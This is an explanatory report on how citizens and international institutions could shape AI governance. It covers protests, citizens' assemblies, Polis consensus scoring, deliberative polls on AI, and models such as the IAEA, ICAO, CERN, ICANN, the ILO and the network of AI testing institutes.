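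Public pressure can affect government decisions in China, especially about local projects. In July 2013, officials in the southern city of Jiangmen canceled a planned uranium-processing plant a day after hundreds of people protested. In August 2016, the city of Lianyungang suspended plans for a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant after several days of demonstrations. In both cases, the protesters opposed a nearby project, and local officials could meet their demand without changing national policy. A campaign against a data center might work in the same way, but a campaign for an international limit on AI would challenge the central leadership.

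National policy can also change after protests, though it is harder to establish that the protests caused the change. In December 2022, China dropped most of its strict COVID controls within two weeks of protests in several cities. The virus was already spreading despite the controls, which were also damaging the economy. The protests may have hastened the change, but the leadership has not published records that would show how much.

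Public pressure had clearer effects in the Soviet Union as the country became more open. In February 1989, after radioactive gas leaked from underground nuclear tests in Kazakhstan, the poet Olzhas Suleimenov founded the Nevada-Semipalatinsk movement. The Soviet government canceled most of the tests planned there that year and carried out the site's last test in October. Kazakhstan's leader closed the site in 1991. The movement could organize openly because Gorbachev had loosened political controls. Campaigners under a stricter government would have fewer options.

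Chinese censors make this kind of organizing difficult. In a 2013 study of Chinese social media, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that censors often left criticism of the government alone but removed posts that might lead to collective action. Citizens might therefore be able to complain about an AI system but not organize against it.

Fear also affects what people tell pollsters. Researchers can reduce the problem with a list experiment, in which they ask two groups of people how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. One group's list includes an extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the groups' averages gives the share who agree with it. Using this method, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found that between 50% and 70% of people supported the Communist Party, compared with above 90% when people were asked directly.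 People may be more open about AI, but a poll on a government-backed AI project could have a similar bias.

An authoritarian government can also use public anger as a bargaining tool. China allowed protests at American diplomatic missions after NATO bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, but prevented them after the Hainan collision in 2001. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss argues that permitting such protests makes it harder for Chinese leaders to back down, which can persuade foreigners that the leaders mean what they say. If crowds protested against an AI agreement with Washington, American negotiators would have to judge whether Beijing was unable to stop them or had chosen not to.

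## Citizens' assemblies and other ways to include ordinary people

A mini-public gives people chosen by lottery the time and information that people answering a poll usually lack. Governments have used mini-publics to consider abortion, climate policy and, more recently, AI. The members' influence depends on who sets the question and whether anyone has promised to respond to their conclusions.

### From the lottery to the official response

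Organizers first invite a large random sample. In 2024 Taiwan's government sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers before choosing 447 people for an assembly on AI and false information, according to Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time. Most people ignore such invitations. Organizers then hold a second lottery among those who accept, as *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) explains. They usually adjust it so that the members match the population in age, gender, region and education.

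Suppose 35% of a country's adults have degrees, and 10,000 invitations produce 400 volunteers, 240 of them graduates. To match the population, a panel of 100 needs 35 graduates and 65 others, so each graduate who volunteers has about a 15% chance of a seat and everyone else has about a 41% chance. This corrects the balance of education but not of traits that nobody measured. For example, if people who distrust the government ignore the invitation, the panel will trust the government more than the public does.

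Members then read briefing materials, question experts and talk in small groups, where a facilitator makes sure everyone can speak. In Taiwan, members met online in groups of ten, with AI helping to run the discussion, and had to persuade the other nine before an idea could go forward.

Members of a citizens' assembly write recommendations and vote on them. In a deliberative poll, a format developed by James Fishkin of Stanford University, members answer the same questionnaire before and after the discussion. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, objects that deliberative polls give citizens no chance to write proposals together. But deliberative polls make it easier to measure how opinions changed, and researchers can compare the members with people who did not take part.

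Finally, officials respond. Members have the most influence when a government promises in advance to accept or reject each recommendation by a fixed date and give its reasons. A close vote should carry little weight, because even a perfectly random sample of 100 people can differ from the population by about ten percentage points. A vote of 90 to 10 is much stronger evidence of what an informed country would choose than a vote of 55 to 45.

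### A hundred seats for the world

A global assembly could give each country seats in proportion to its population. With 100 seats and a world population of about 8.2 billion, each seat would represent about 82 million people. The table compares this with giving each of the 193 UN members an equal number of seats, and with allocating seats based on computing power in the largest known AI clusters.

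| | By population | Equal for each country | By computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4 | 0.5 | 75 |
| China | 17 | 0.5 | 15 |
| India | 18 | 0.5 | (included below) |
| All other countries | 61 | 98.5 | 10 |

Allocating seats by population treats people equally, but it gives the two countries that control most of the computing power just 21 seats between them. Only about 20 countries have enough people for a full seat. A country of 5 million would have about a 6% chance of getting one.

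Four people also cannot reflect a country as divided as the United States. If Americans were evenly split on a question, all four members would be on the same side about one time in eight. Organizers would learn more about what Americans and Chinese would each accept by holding a national assembly in each country with the same briefing materials.

The first global citizens' assembly met in 2021 to discuss climate change. Its organizers used NASA data on population density to choose places for the lottery, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), and local groups then found people near each place. The 100 members came from 49 countries, so most countries had no member.

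A second assembly, on food and climate, had 105 members from 60 countries and territories and met between January and March 2026, according to Global Assembly's *22 Calls to Action*. Its organizers slightly favored regions vulnerable to climate change. An AI assembly could likewise give extra seats to countries that depend on foreign models, but its organizers would have to defend that choice to everyone who lost a seat.

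### Mapping opinion with Polis

Online tools can include many more people. Polis, begun in 2012, asks participants to write short statements and to agree with, disagree with or pass on other people's. The software records each vote as 1, −1 or 0 and places people who vote alike near one another on a map (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, *Polis*, 2021). It then divides them into two to five opinion groups. Taiwan used Polis when deciding how to regulate Uber.

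Polis looks for statements that every group tends to accept. Its group-informed score multiplies together the share of each group that agrees, so a group with 20% of the participants counts as much as one with 80%.

| | Large group agrees | Small group agrees | Overall vote | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 90% | 30% | 78% | 0.27 |
| Statement B | 65% | 60% | 64% | 0.39 |

Statement A wins an ordinary vote, but B wins on the group score because a majority of each group supports it. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, even a small group can keep a statement from scoring highly under this formula if its members unite against it.

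In practice, Polis adds 1 to the number of people in a group who agree and 2 to the number who voted. This smoothing stops a few votes from having too much effect. If three people vote and all agree, their support counts as 80% instead of 100%, and a group with no votes counts as 50%. With 80 and 20 voters in the example above, the scores become 0.28 and 0.38, so B still scores higher.

The score can also rank a statement that most of one group doesn't support above one that has majority support in both. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with groups of 70 and 30 people and two statements that 60 people support. One has 60% support in each group and scores 0.36. The other has the support of everyone in the small group and 43% of the large one, and scores 0.43. Remesh, another platform, uses the lowest level of support in any group, so it would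 rank the first statement higher (0.60 against 0.43). This seems closer to what most people mean by common ground.

Both methods also depend on how the organizers or the software draw the groups. To score a statement, Blair and colleagues instead divide people by how they voted on each of the other statements in turn, measure the statement's support on both sides of every division and average the results. Most participants see only some of the statements, so many votes are missing. In their tests, this approach was much less sensitive to missing votes than the Polis method.

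Polis participants usually volunteer, so a high score shows agreement among the people who took part, and no formula can correct for that self-selection. The Computational Democracy Project, which makes Polis, acknowledges in *Criticisms of the Methodology* that participants may also see results while they are still voting. Polis is therefore better for finding proposals that a representative assembly could examine than for showing what a country's people want.

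Such tools can work between hostile groups, at least among people willing to use them. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes online dialogues among about 138 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders after the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the war that followed. Researchers combined the dialogues with AI to look for statements with high support in every group. The final statements had at least 84% support on each side. But the participants already worked for peace, so the result is weak evidence of what most Israelis or Palestinians would accept.

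### What deliberative polls on AI have found

Stanford researchers have run several deliberative polls on AI. One, sponsored by Meta, asked 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States how chatbots should behave (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Navigating the Future of AI*). Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* that the views of people with and without experience of using chatbots moved closer together.

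In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that can plan and act for a user. They favored using agents for low-risk tasks but were cautious about using them in medicine and finance, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. They became more open to those uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action. Stanford's announcement gives no percentages, so it doesn't show how strongly people felt.

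The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on Colorado's AI law, which covers systems that help make decisions about people in areas such as work, housing and health care. The poll compared 202 participants from across the country with a control group of 273, and 52 participants from Colorado with a control group of 67. Control groups help separate the effect of deliberation from that of news everyone heard. However, if researchers compared only the final answers, they would need a difference of about 9 points nationally, or 18 in Colorado, to easily rule out chance.

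Smaller and faster exercises are also common. In November 2025, 40 people in French-speaking Switzerland wrote 20 proposals on AI. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) presents them alongside a survey of 734 residents. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, runs repeated "Global Dialogues" on AI across many countries. Its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* describes the latest round, which asked what people want from AI agents. Frequent rounds can keep up with the technology better than a long assembly can, but they give participants less time to learn.

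These exercises mostly concern products and domestic rules. They show that ordinary people can discuss AI sensibly, but they are weak evidence of what people would conclude about inspections or a joint limit with a rival country.

### AI-written statements and people who lose the vote

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind led by Michael Henry Tessler published an experiment with the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of small groups each wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings to choose a statement. Members then criticized the statement, and the system wrote a new version.

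In research involving 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. The team repeated the exercise with a representative British sample over three weekly one-hour sessions. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) points out that those sessions left out the expert testimony a real assembly would have. The experiment therefore tested how people combine their existing opinions more than how they learn.

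The later analysis found that ambiguous statements did not win over opponents, which somewhat eases the worry that AI produces agreement by being vague. Another worry is that a statement can please most of a group but be unacceptable to a minority. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) addresses this with a stronger rule. If 30% of participants all prefer at least 70% of the possible statements to the proposed one, they can rule it out.

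Many disputes will still end with some people losing. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (April 2026), Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues tested whether AI could help those people see the decision as fair. They recruited 181 American online workers to vote on three proposals, including a $30 minimum wage. Some first gave an AI a 45-minute interview about their lives and opinions. Some saw a chart of other participants' predicted views and could listen to recordings of their experiences. Others did both or neither. The system told all participants that they had lost, however they voted.

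The chart raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations, a fairly large effect, and made people feel they understood it better. It also seemed to make them more willing to comply, though that effect was smaller and less certain. It did not measurably change which policies they supported. The interview made people feel more heard but did not significantly increase their trust. Among those who had given an interview, the chart raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest these people had invested more in the process and so reacted more strongly to losing.

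The decisions were simulated, so nobody actually received a lower wage. The researchers chose who appeared on the chart so that most people seemed to disagree with the participant, and the chart still increased trust. A government could use the same method to make a rigged decision look fair. Such a tool would need outside auditors to check the votes and confirm that the recordings came from a fair sample.

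### Whether officials acted on the results

Taiwan offers the most encouraging case. On March 23, 2024, its assembly discussed how to deal with deepfakes (convincing AI-made imitations of real people) and other false information, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*. Tang says that more than 85% of members were happy with the final policies and the rest could accept them, and that the legislature passed a law on digital signatures in May and one against fraud in July. The fraud law lets officials fine platforms that fail to remove fake advertisements, according to Melbourne Asia Review's *How Taiwan is trying to defend its democracy from mis/disinformation*.

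Tang also cites official figures showing that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94%. The drop is better evidence for the law than for the assembly, since fines might have worked just as well without an assembly. Tang's own ministry helped organize the assembly, and politicians already had good reason to act against scams. But no party had a majority in the legislature, and evidence that people of different views supported the same measures may have helped legislators act quickly.

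Ordinary consultations have done worse. On a scale that runs from informing the public to letting it decide, Aaronson and Moreno placed Australia, Colombia and the United States below "responsive". Colombia published its final AI plan six days after comments closed and did not identify any changes the comments had led to. Australia did more. It published a response that linked public concerns to planned actions, and it set up a temporary expert group. The American agency did not show how comments had affected its report.

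The 2021 Global Assembly on the climate and ecological crisis had much less influence than its members had hoped. They spent 68 hours on it over 11 weeks, according to the Research Institute for Sustainability's *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis Evaluation Report*. Conway-Lamb, Chalaye and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing the Global Assembly's influence*, found that neither the UN climate conference nor any government formally endorsed the assembly's declaration. The organizers presented it on the first day of the conference, by which time governments had already been negotiating for months. The share of members who expected the assembly to make a considerable difference fell from about 70% at the start to just over 50% after the conference.

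The 2026 assembly on food and climate agreed on 22 recommendations, each with at least 85% support. Support for protecting forests and reducing industrial animal farming rose by 29 percentage points, according to Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world’s food and climate agenda* (2026). Rich Wilson, who wrote it, works for the foundation behind the assembly. He acknowledges that governments still have to decide whether to listen. A coalition that includes Brazil has endorsed the process, which gives this assembly a better start than the first one had.

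Even a strong promise from a leader may not be enough to get an assembly's proposals adopted. President Emmanuel Macron said that the proposals of France's 2019–20 climate assembly would go forward "without a filter". The assembly made 149, and several became law, but the government weakened or dropped many others. Members later gave the government's response an average score of 3.3 out of 10. In Ireland, by contrast, a third of the members of the convention that recommended same-sex marriage were politicians, and voters approved the change in a 2015 referendum. The politicians could explain the proposal to their parties, though their presence may also have influenced the convention's citizen members.

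### Experts, sponsors and fear of speaking

Whoever chooses the experts can influence the result. Conway-Lamb and colleagues found that members of the 2021 Global Assembly expressed a narrower range of views than the wider public debate. Climate denial was absent, more radical proposals were rare, and members said little about adapting to a warmer world. This may be because the experts and organizers concentrated on what governments could do soon. Defenders reply that mini-publics are fairly hard to manipulate, and *From Clicks to Consensus* cites research supporting this, but members can hardly consider arguments that nobody presents to them.

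Getting balanced expert advice would be a serious problem for a citizens' assembly on AI, because many experts work for the companies involved and others strongly disagree about the danger. Organizers could let each opposing camp choose some of the speakers, publish the briefing materials before the sessions and give members money to call their own witnesses. Members would still have to decide which experts to believe, as juries do.

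Sponsors have even more influence through the questions they choose. The 2025 forum on agents involved six companies, including Meta and Microsoft. Outside groups checked the materials for balance, but the guiding questions in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Neither covers whether companies should delay more capable agents. The companies can learn about their products from the answers, but they should not present the answers as public consent to the pace of development.

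The 2021 organizers wanted governments and funders to have no influence, so they did not seek formal UN endorsement. They also decided against steering members toward coal and other fossil fuels, although they expected these to be important at the conference. This independence gave members more freedom, but it also left officials with no obligation to respond. A better arrangement would have a public body promise to respond while an independent group chose the experts and ran the sessions.

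There is no world government to make such a promise. A report by the nonprofit Connected by Data, summarized by The Living Library, suggests that citizens could review AI summits and scientific reports. For example, an assembly could read the UN Scientific Panel's next report and send questions to the governments at the next Global Dialogue. Those governments could agree to reply in writing without giving citizens a vote. Giving permanent seats to people who don't represent governments would be a much larger change.

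Authoritarian governments create a harder problem. A member from China may fear that officials will read a transcript or recognize a recorded voice, and a local group may need official approval to recruit anyone. Suppose a 100-member assembly includes 17 people from China, and 50 of the other 83 members support a proposal. If all 17 felt they had to follow their government, the vote could be 67 to 33 or 50 to 50, depending on what Beijing wanted.

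Secret ballots and pseudonyms would help protect members from surveillance but not from censorship at home, which affects what they know before they arrive. Publishing results by country would let readers see whether one country's members had all voted alike, but it would reveal the vote of anyone who was the only member from a country. Organizers could instead publish the overall result with and without members from countries where speech is dangerous, which would protect individuals if there were enough such countries.

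Public deliberation is still possible in China when officials accept the subject. In 2005, more than 200 randomly chosen residents of Zeguo township ranked 30 proposed public works after a deliberative poll, and the local government funded their top choices. A similar exercise might work for AI in hospitals or schools, but it would be much less credible on whether the state should limit its own military AI.

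### Decisions for citizens, and decisions that need secrecy or speed

Citizens can contribute most to decisions that evidence alone cannot settle because they require a choice between values. An expert may estimate that a two-year delay would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 3%, but the people who would bear both the risk and the delay should decide whether that reduction is worth waiting longer for new medicines.

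| Decision | Role for citizens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which uses of AI to forbid | Recommend rules | Mostly a question of values |
| How much delay to accept for less risk | Recommend a balance | Experts can estimate effects but not decide what they are worth |
| When to lift a limit | Say what risk is acceptable | Experts must test whether AI meets the standard |
| How to test for help with biological weapons | Review the general policy | The details could help attackers |
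| The least a government will accept from a rival | Advise on broad aims | The rival could exploit the exact figure |
| How to answer an urgent incident warning | Set rules beforehand and review the response | Officials may have minutes or hours |

Officials often have good reasons for secrecy, but they can also use it to hide mistakes. A citizens' assembly could recommend how soon the government must tell the public about a serious AI incident. An inspector with security clearance could then report each year on how often officials met the deadline, without revealing what any warning contained.

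A mini-public's conclusions do not amount to approval by the wider public. Members may change their minds after weeks of study, but that alone gives other voters no reason to change theirs. A government that wanted to ratify an AI agreement would still have to persuade those voters, and it could use the members' reasons to do so.

Large assemblies also move slowly compared with AI. According to Democracy Without Borders, organizers of the 2026 global assembly held the first lottery in September 2025, and the assembly finished about six months later. At the recent pace of progress, the length of tasks AI can handle could double or triple in that time. An assembly would therefore do better to recommend what a developer must prove before release than to judge a particular model. Officials could recall some members when the evidence changed, which would be much faster than holding a new lottery.

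## Which institutions could carry the work

An agreement on AI would need somebody to assess evidence, pass on warnings, set standards, inspect data centers, run joint research, share the benefits and hear from the public. Other fields have institutions for all of these jobs. A catalogue by Maas and Villalobos, cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), lists seven types of institution that researchers had proposed for AI by 2023. One of the researchers' most common examples for enforcement is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

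### Jobs that get in each other's way

People tell an institution less if it can punish them. In 1975 the American aviation regulator invited pilots to report their own mistakes, but many feared penalties. The next year NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead, and it removes names from them. AI companies would probably also report near misses more readily to an office that could not fine them.

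An institution that promotes a technology can become less effective at controlling it. The US Atomic Energy Commission both encouraged nuclear power and regulated it until Congress gave the two jobs to separate agencies in 1974. A body that paid for AI projects in poorer countries would likewise have a reason to overlook the projects' faults.

Scientists who assess evidence need to publish it, but inspectors must keep most of what they see confidential. The IAEA's Statute, for example, bars staff from revealing industrial secrets they learn at work. A scientist who also inspected data centers could not cite the best evidence, and companies might suspect that their secrets had influenced a published finding.

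Separating the jobs also has a drawback. The American experts who planned nuclear control in 1946 argued that a body concerned only with enforcement would not know enough to recognize new threats, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. They wanted the enforcers to be among the best researchers in the field. The argument applies strongly to AI, because an inspector who has never trained a large model may not notice signs that a company is hiding one.

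### Why the Baruch Plan failed and the IAEA did not

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's dangerous nuclear materials and facilities. The plan relied more on ownership than on inspection, and it left out punishments to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, added "immediate and certain" punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto.

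The Soviet Union wanted a ban on nuclear weapons before controls, but the United States refused to give up its bombs until the controls were working. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote had no effect because the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council.

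Better drafting might not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes Soviet documents showing that Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies that November, but within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. In August 1945 he had also started a crash program to build a bomb. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, said decades later that Stalin would never have given up the bomb and knew that President Truman would not give up American weapons either. This looks like a deadlock, in which neither side preferred mutual restraint.

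President Eisenhower proposed a much less ambitious agency in December 1953. The Soviet Union was skeptical, but in 1955 it offered to contribute nuclear material and accepted an American draft as a basis for negotiation, according to an American record at the National Security Archive. Seventy states signed the agency's Statute in October 1956, as *Atoms for Peace* reports, and the agency opened the next year.

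The IAEA required little of the Cold War rivals, who kept their weapons and their own nuclear plants. Under its Statute, inspections covered only what the agency supplied or what states asked it to cover. The Board can report a violation but not punish it, so the Soviet Union kept its Security Council veto over enforcement. Members also got help with civilian nuclear technology. According to *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, Moscow expected political influence and scientific contacts, and did not want the United States to dominate the field.

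The Soviet Union had also tested its own bomb in 1949, so it no longer had to fear that an international agency would preserve an American monopoly. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a similar warning that rivals will not regard an AI proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. China would not regard a limit that froze today's AI rankings as fair.

The IAEA acquired its stronger inspection powers after both superpowers had decided to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Finke argues that states accepted such intrusive checks because they feared nuclear war. Fear is only part of the explanation, because the non-proliferation treaty does not require the five recognized nuclear powers to accept inspections. An AI agency built the same way would exempt the United States and China, and so miss most of the world's AI computing power.

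### What an IAEA for AI would inherit

The IAEA's Board has 35 members. Thirteen seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the other 22, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024). Most decisions need a simple majority, and no member has a veto. This is a reasonable compromise between power and representation. The same arrangement could guarantee seats to the two leading AI countries without letting either block a finding.

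The IAEA's limits appear when its Board finds a violation. On September 9, 2026, the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*). The vote was 23 to 3 with eight abstentions (Al-Monitor, 2026). The referral came about 15 months after the Board had found Iran in breach. Inspectors had been unable to visit key sites since Israel and the United States attacked Iran. Russia and China voted against the referral, and both have vetoes in the Security Council.

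The International Atomic Energy Agency handled six cases of non-compliance by 2022, according to VCDNP (2022), a research center in Vienna. Iraq hid a weapons program from inspectors until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea expelled the inspectors and, in 2006, tested a bomb. But most members have never been found in breach, and an inspectorate that exposes a few violators early is worth having.

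*Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) argues that governments don't want anything this elaborate for AI, and that AI weapons, unlike atomic bombs, will be neither expensive nor hard to hide. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) replies that developers still need huge amounts of equipment and electricity, and projects training runs 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's by 2030 if trends continue. This reply is less convincing now because most Claude models released in 2026 used less than five times the computation usually estimated for GPT-4.

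The IAEA's work on sharing benefits is easier to copy. Since 2019 it has kept a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for members to buy if a political dispute cuts off their normal supply. A similar reserve of computing time, with open models ready to run on it, could protect hospitals and banks in countries that depend on foreign AI.

### Certifying countries, as aviation does

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has 193 member states, including the United States, China and Russia. Its 36-member Council adopts safety standards by a two-thirds vote, usually after about two years of work. A government that cannot or will not follow a standard must say so. ICAO checks how well governments supervise their airlines, but it cannot ground an aircraft.

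Individual countries enforce the standards set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The United States assesses whether other governments meet them and can stop airlines from countries that fall short from adding American routes. It restricted Mexican airlines this way from May 2021 until September 2023. The airlines lost business because of their government's poor supervision, which gave them a reason to press for better regulation.

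In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions instead of companies or individual AI systems, checking whether each government's rules and supervision met a common standard. Members could then ban imports made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions and refuse to sell chips to those jurisdictions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* lists the International Civil Aviation Organization among the proposal's models, along with the International Maritime Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which publicly names countries with weak controls on money laundering.

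Under the proposal, foreign inspectors would examine the regulator, which would keep them away from most companies' secrets. The proposal also suits a world in which only a few countries host frontier developers. The import ban would be hard to enforce at the border. Refusing to sell chips is more practical, but it would have little effect on the country that controls the supply.

Certification also depends on regulators being honest and competent. American officials had approved the Boeing 737 MAX before its two fatal crashes. After the second, on March 10, 2019, China grounded the aircraft within a day and the European Union followed. The United States grounded it on March 13. The other governments had normally relied on American approval, but they could withdraw that trust quickly, even from the leading power. They could act because the planes were flying in their airspace, but they could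 not have stopped an AI model running in an American data center.

### CERN and joint research

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, began in 1954 with 12 member states. Each member state now has one vote on its governing council and pays roughly in proportion to its national income. The founding convention rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results. This made it easier for scientists from the Soviet bloc to take part during the Cold War, although their governments were not members. In November 2024, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, CERN ended its cooperation with Russia.

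"A CERN for AI" can mean either a shared laboratory for safety research, which could publish most of its work as CERN does, or a joint project to build frontier AI itself. The results of a joint frontier project would have military value, so its members could neither publish them nor easily trust one another with them. The project would also add another competitor to the race unless governments shut down the others, which would require something close to the international monopoly that the Baruch Plan proposed for atomic energy.

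Bucknall and colleagues note that rivals have pooled money and skills on large projects, including the International Space Station and the ITER fusion reactor. ITER is nine years behind schedule, and private companies may overtake it. A joint AI laboratory would face even faster competitors. It would probably do better with small projects that finish within months, such as finding flaws in verification devices.

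### ICANN and shared administration

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California nonprofit founded in 1998, coordinates the system that lets computers find internet addresses. The US government gave up its formal oversight of ICANN in 2016. Companies, technical groups and users help choose its 16 voting directors. Governments, including the American and Chinese ones, can only advise, and the directors can reject their unanimous advice with a 60% vote.

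ICANN's power comes from contracts. A company that wants to run a domain such as .org must accept its terms, because a domain outside the common system would be almost useless. Rivals stay involved because they need that system too. In March 2022 ICANN refused Ukraine's request to disconnect Russian domains, saying its job was to keep the internet working for everyone.

The public's role in ICANN has been disappointing. In 2000 ICANN let internet users around the world elect five directors, but only about 34,000 voted. It then dropped direct elections. Today an organization for individual users chooses one director. In 2019 ICANN removed limits on the price of .org addresses, although thousands of public comments overwhelmingly opposed the change.

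AI has no common system that every developer must join, so an ICANN for AI would have little power over anyone. The model would work better for a narrow technical service that all sides needed, such as issuing identification numbers for AI agents so that someone harmed by an agent could trace it to its operator.

### A vote for companies and citizens

The International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919, gives people outside government a formal vote. Each of its 187 member states sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to an annual conference. Each delegate votes individually, so a worker delegate can vote against their own government. In 1981, Poland's worker delegate was Lech Wałęsa, who led Solidarity, a trade union independent of the communist state.

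An ILO convention, a type of treaty, needs two-thirds of the votes cast to be adopted, or 499 votes if all 748 delegates vote. Governments hold 374 votes, so even if they all agreed, they would need 125 more from employers and workers. Employers could not block a convention alone, because they hold 187 votes and would need 250.

A government must put each ILO convention before its legislature or another competent authority, normally within a year, but it does not have to ratify it. Every member has ratified the 1999 convention on the worst forms of child labor, while fewer than a third have ratified the first convention, on working hours. Unions and employers can complain to the ILO when a government breaks a convention it has ratified. In 2000 the ILO used its strongest power for the first time, asking members to review their dealings with Myanmar because of forced labor there. Myanmar accepted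 an ILO representative two years later, though the abuses continued.

Governments must nominate the employer and worker delegates in agreement with the country's most representative organizations. A committee hears objections, and the conference can exclude a delegate by a two-thirds vote. These safeguards work poorly where the state controls the unions or the companies. After the Soviet Union rejoined in 1954, Western employers complained for years that its employer delegates were state managers. China's only legal trade union federation answers to the Communist Party.

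If 63 governments each controlled all four of their country's delegates, they would have 252 votes, enough to block any convention. With only the two government delegates each, they would have 126, about half the number needed.

An AI conference could copy the ILO's formula, with each country sending two delegates for its government, one for technology companies and one for citizens. Most countries have no frontier developer, so their company delegates would probably come from businesses that buy AI. Those businesses would have good reason to want reliable products, but the few developers bound by the rules could feel outvoted. The ILO faced a similar problem among states and reserved ten government seats on its executive body for the major industrial countries. An AI conference could reserve a few executive seats for frontier developers without giving them a veto.

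Choosing citizens' representatives would be harder. A trade union has members who pay dues and can vote out its leaders, but no organization represents AI users or the public in that way. A government would tend to appoint someone who agreed with it. Campaign groups know the subject but are unelected, and ICANN's experience suggests few people would vote in a global election.

The best method may be for each country to choose a panel by lottery and let the panel elect one of its members as the delegate. The delegate would explain each vote to the panel, which could send someone else the next year. If a panel cost $500,000, panels in 187 countries would cost about $94 million, so small neighboring countries might share one. An independent body would have to run the lottery, and the conference would need the power to reject a delegate if the lottery was rigged.

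Some governments would still send an obedient citizen or none at all. At the ILO, if a country sends an employer but no worker, or the reverse, the one who comes may speak but not vote. Under the same rule, a government that wanted its company's vote would have to send a citizen too, although the rule could not make that citizen free to disagree.

### The network of government testing institutes

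The ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science already test AI together. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists them as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until late 2025, when the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. It publishes tests and guidance but cannot compel companies to do anything.

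In a 2024 pilot, American, British and Singaporean teams tested the same open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on mathematics, reading and general knowledge. According to Singapore AISI, they used two testing platforms and recorded details such as how much randomness they allowed in the answers. This let them see how different methods affected the results. If American and Chinese testers ever reported different scores for one model, officials would need to know whether the testing methods differed or one side had lied.

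A second exercise, in February 2025, tested safeguards in ten languages. A third, that July, tested AI agents that could use tools for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks. Other AI models judged the agents' actions, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). The United States did not take part in the third exercise.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each member did in three testing exercises. Singapore ran every test in the multilingual exercise on its own platform. In the exercise on agents, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but there is no record that they ran any models. There is also no record that Canada ran models in any of the three exercises, so lack of money cannot fully explain why some members did not. The AI judges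 were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, languages whose speakers had the least control over the tests. The paper recommends that each participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

Members of the network also depend on decisions in Washington, and an institute that another government can cut off from the models is a weak base for international inspection. The American institute promised in February 2026 to keep advocating "for U.S. interests" in the network, according to its parent agency, NIST (2026). CGTN's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) reports that in October the Trump administration reversed an earlier decision and let American developers give Britain early access to models for safety testing.

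China is not a member of the network. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) reports that the network excluded it at the start. In February 2025 Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which calls itself China's counterpart to the other institutes. According to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), the association mainly represents China abroad and does not test models itself, though some of its member institutions do.

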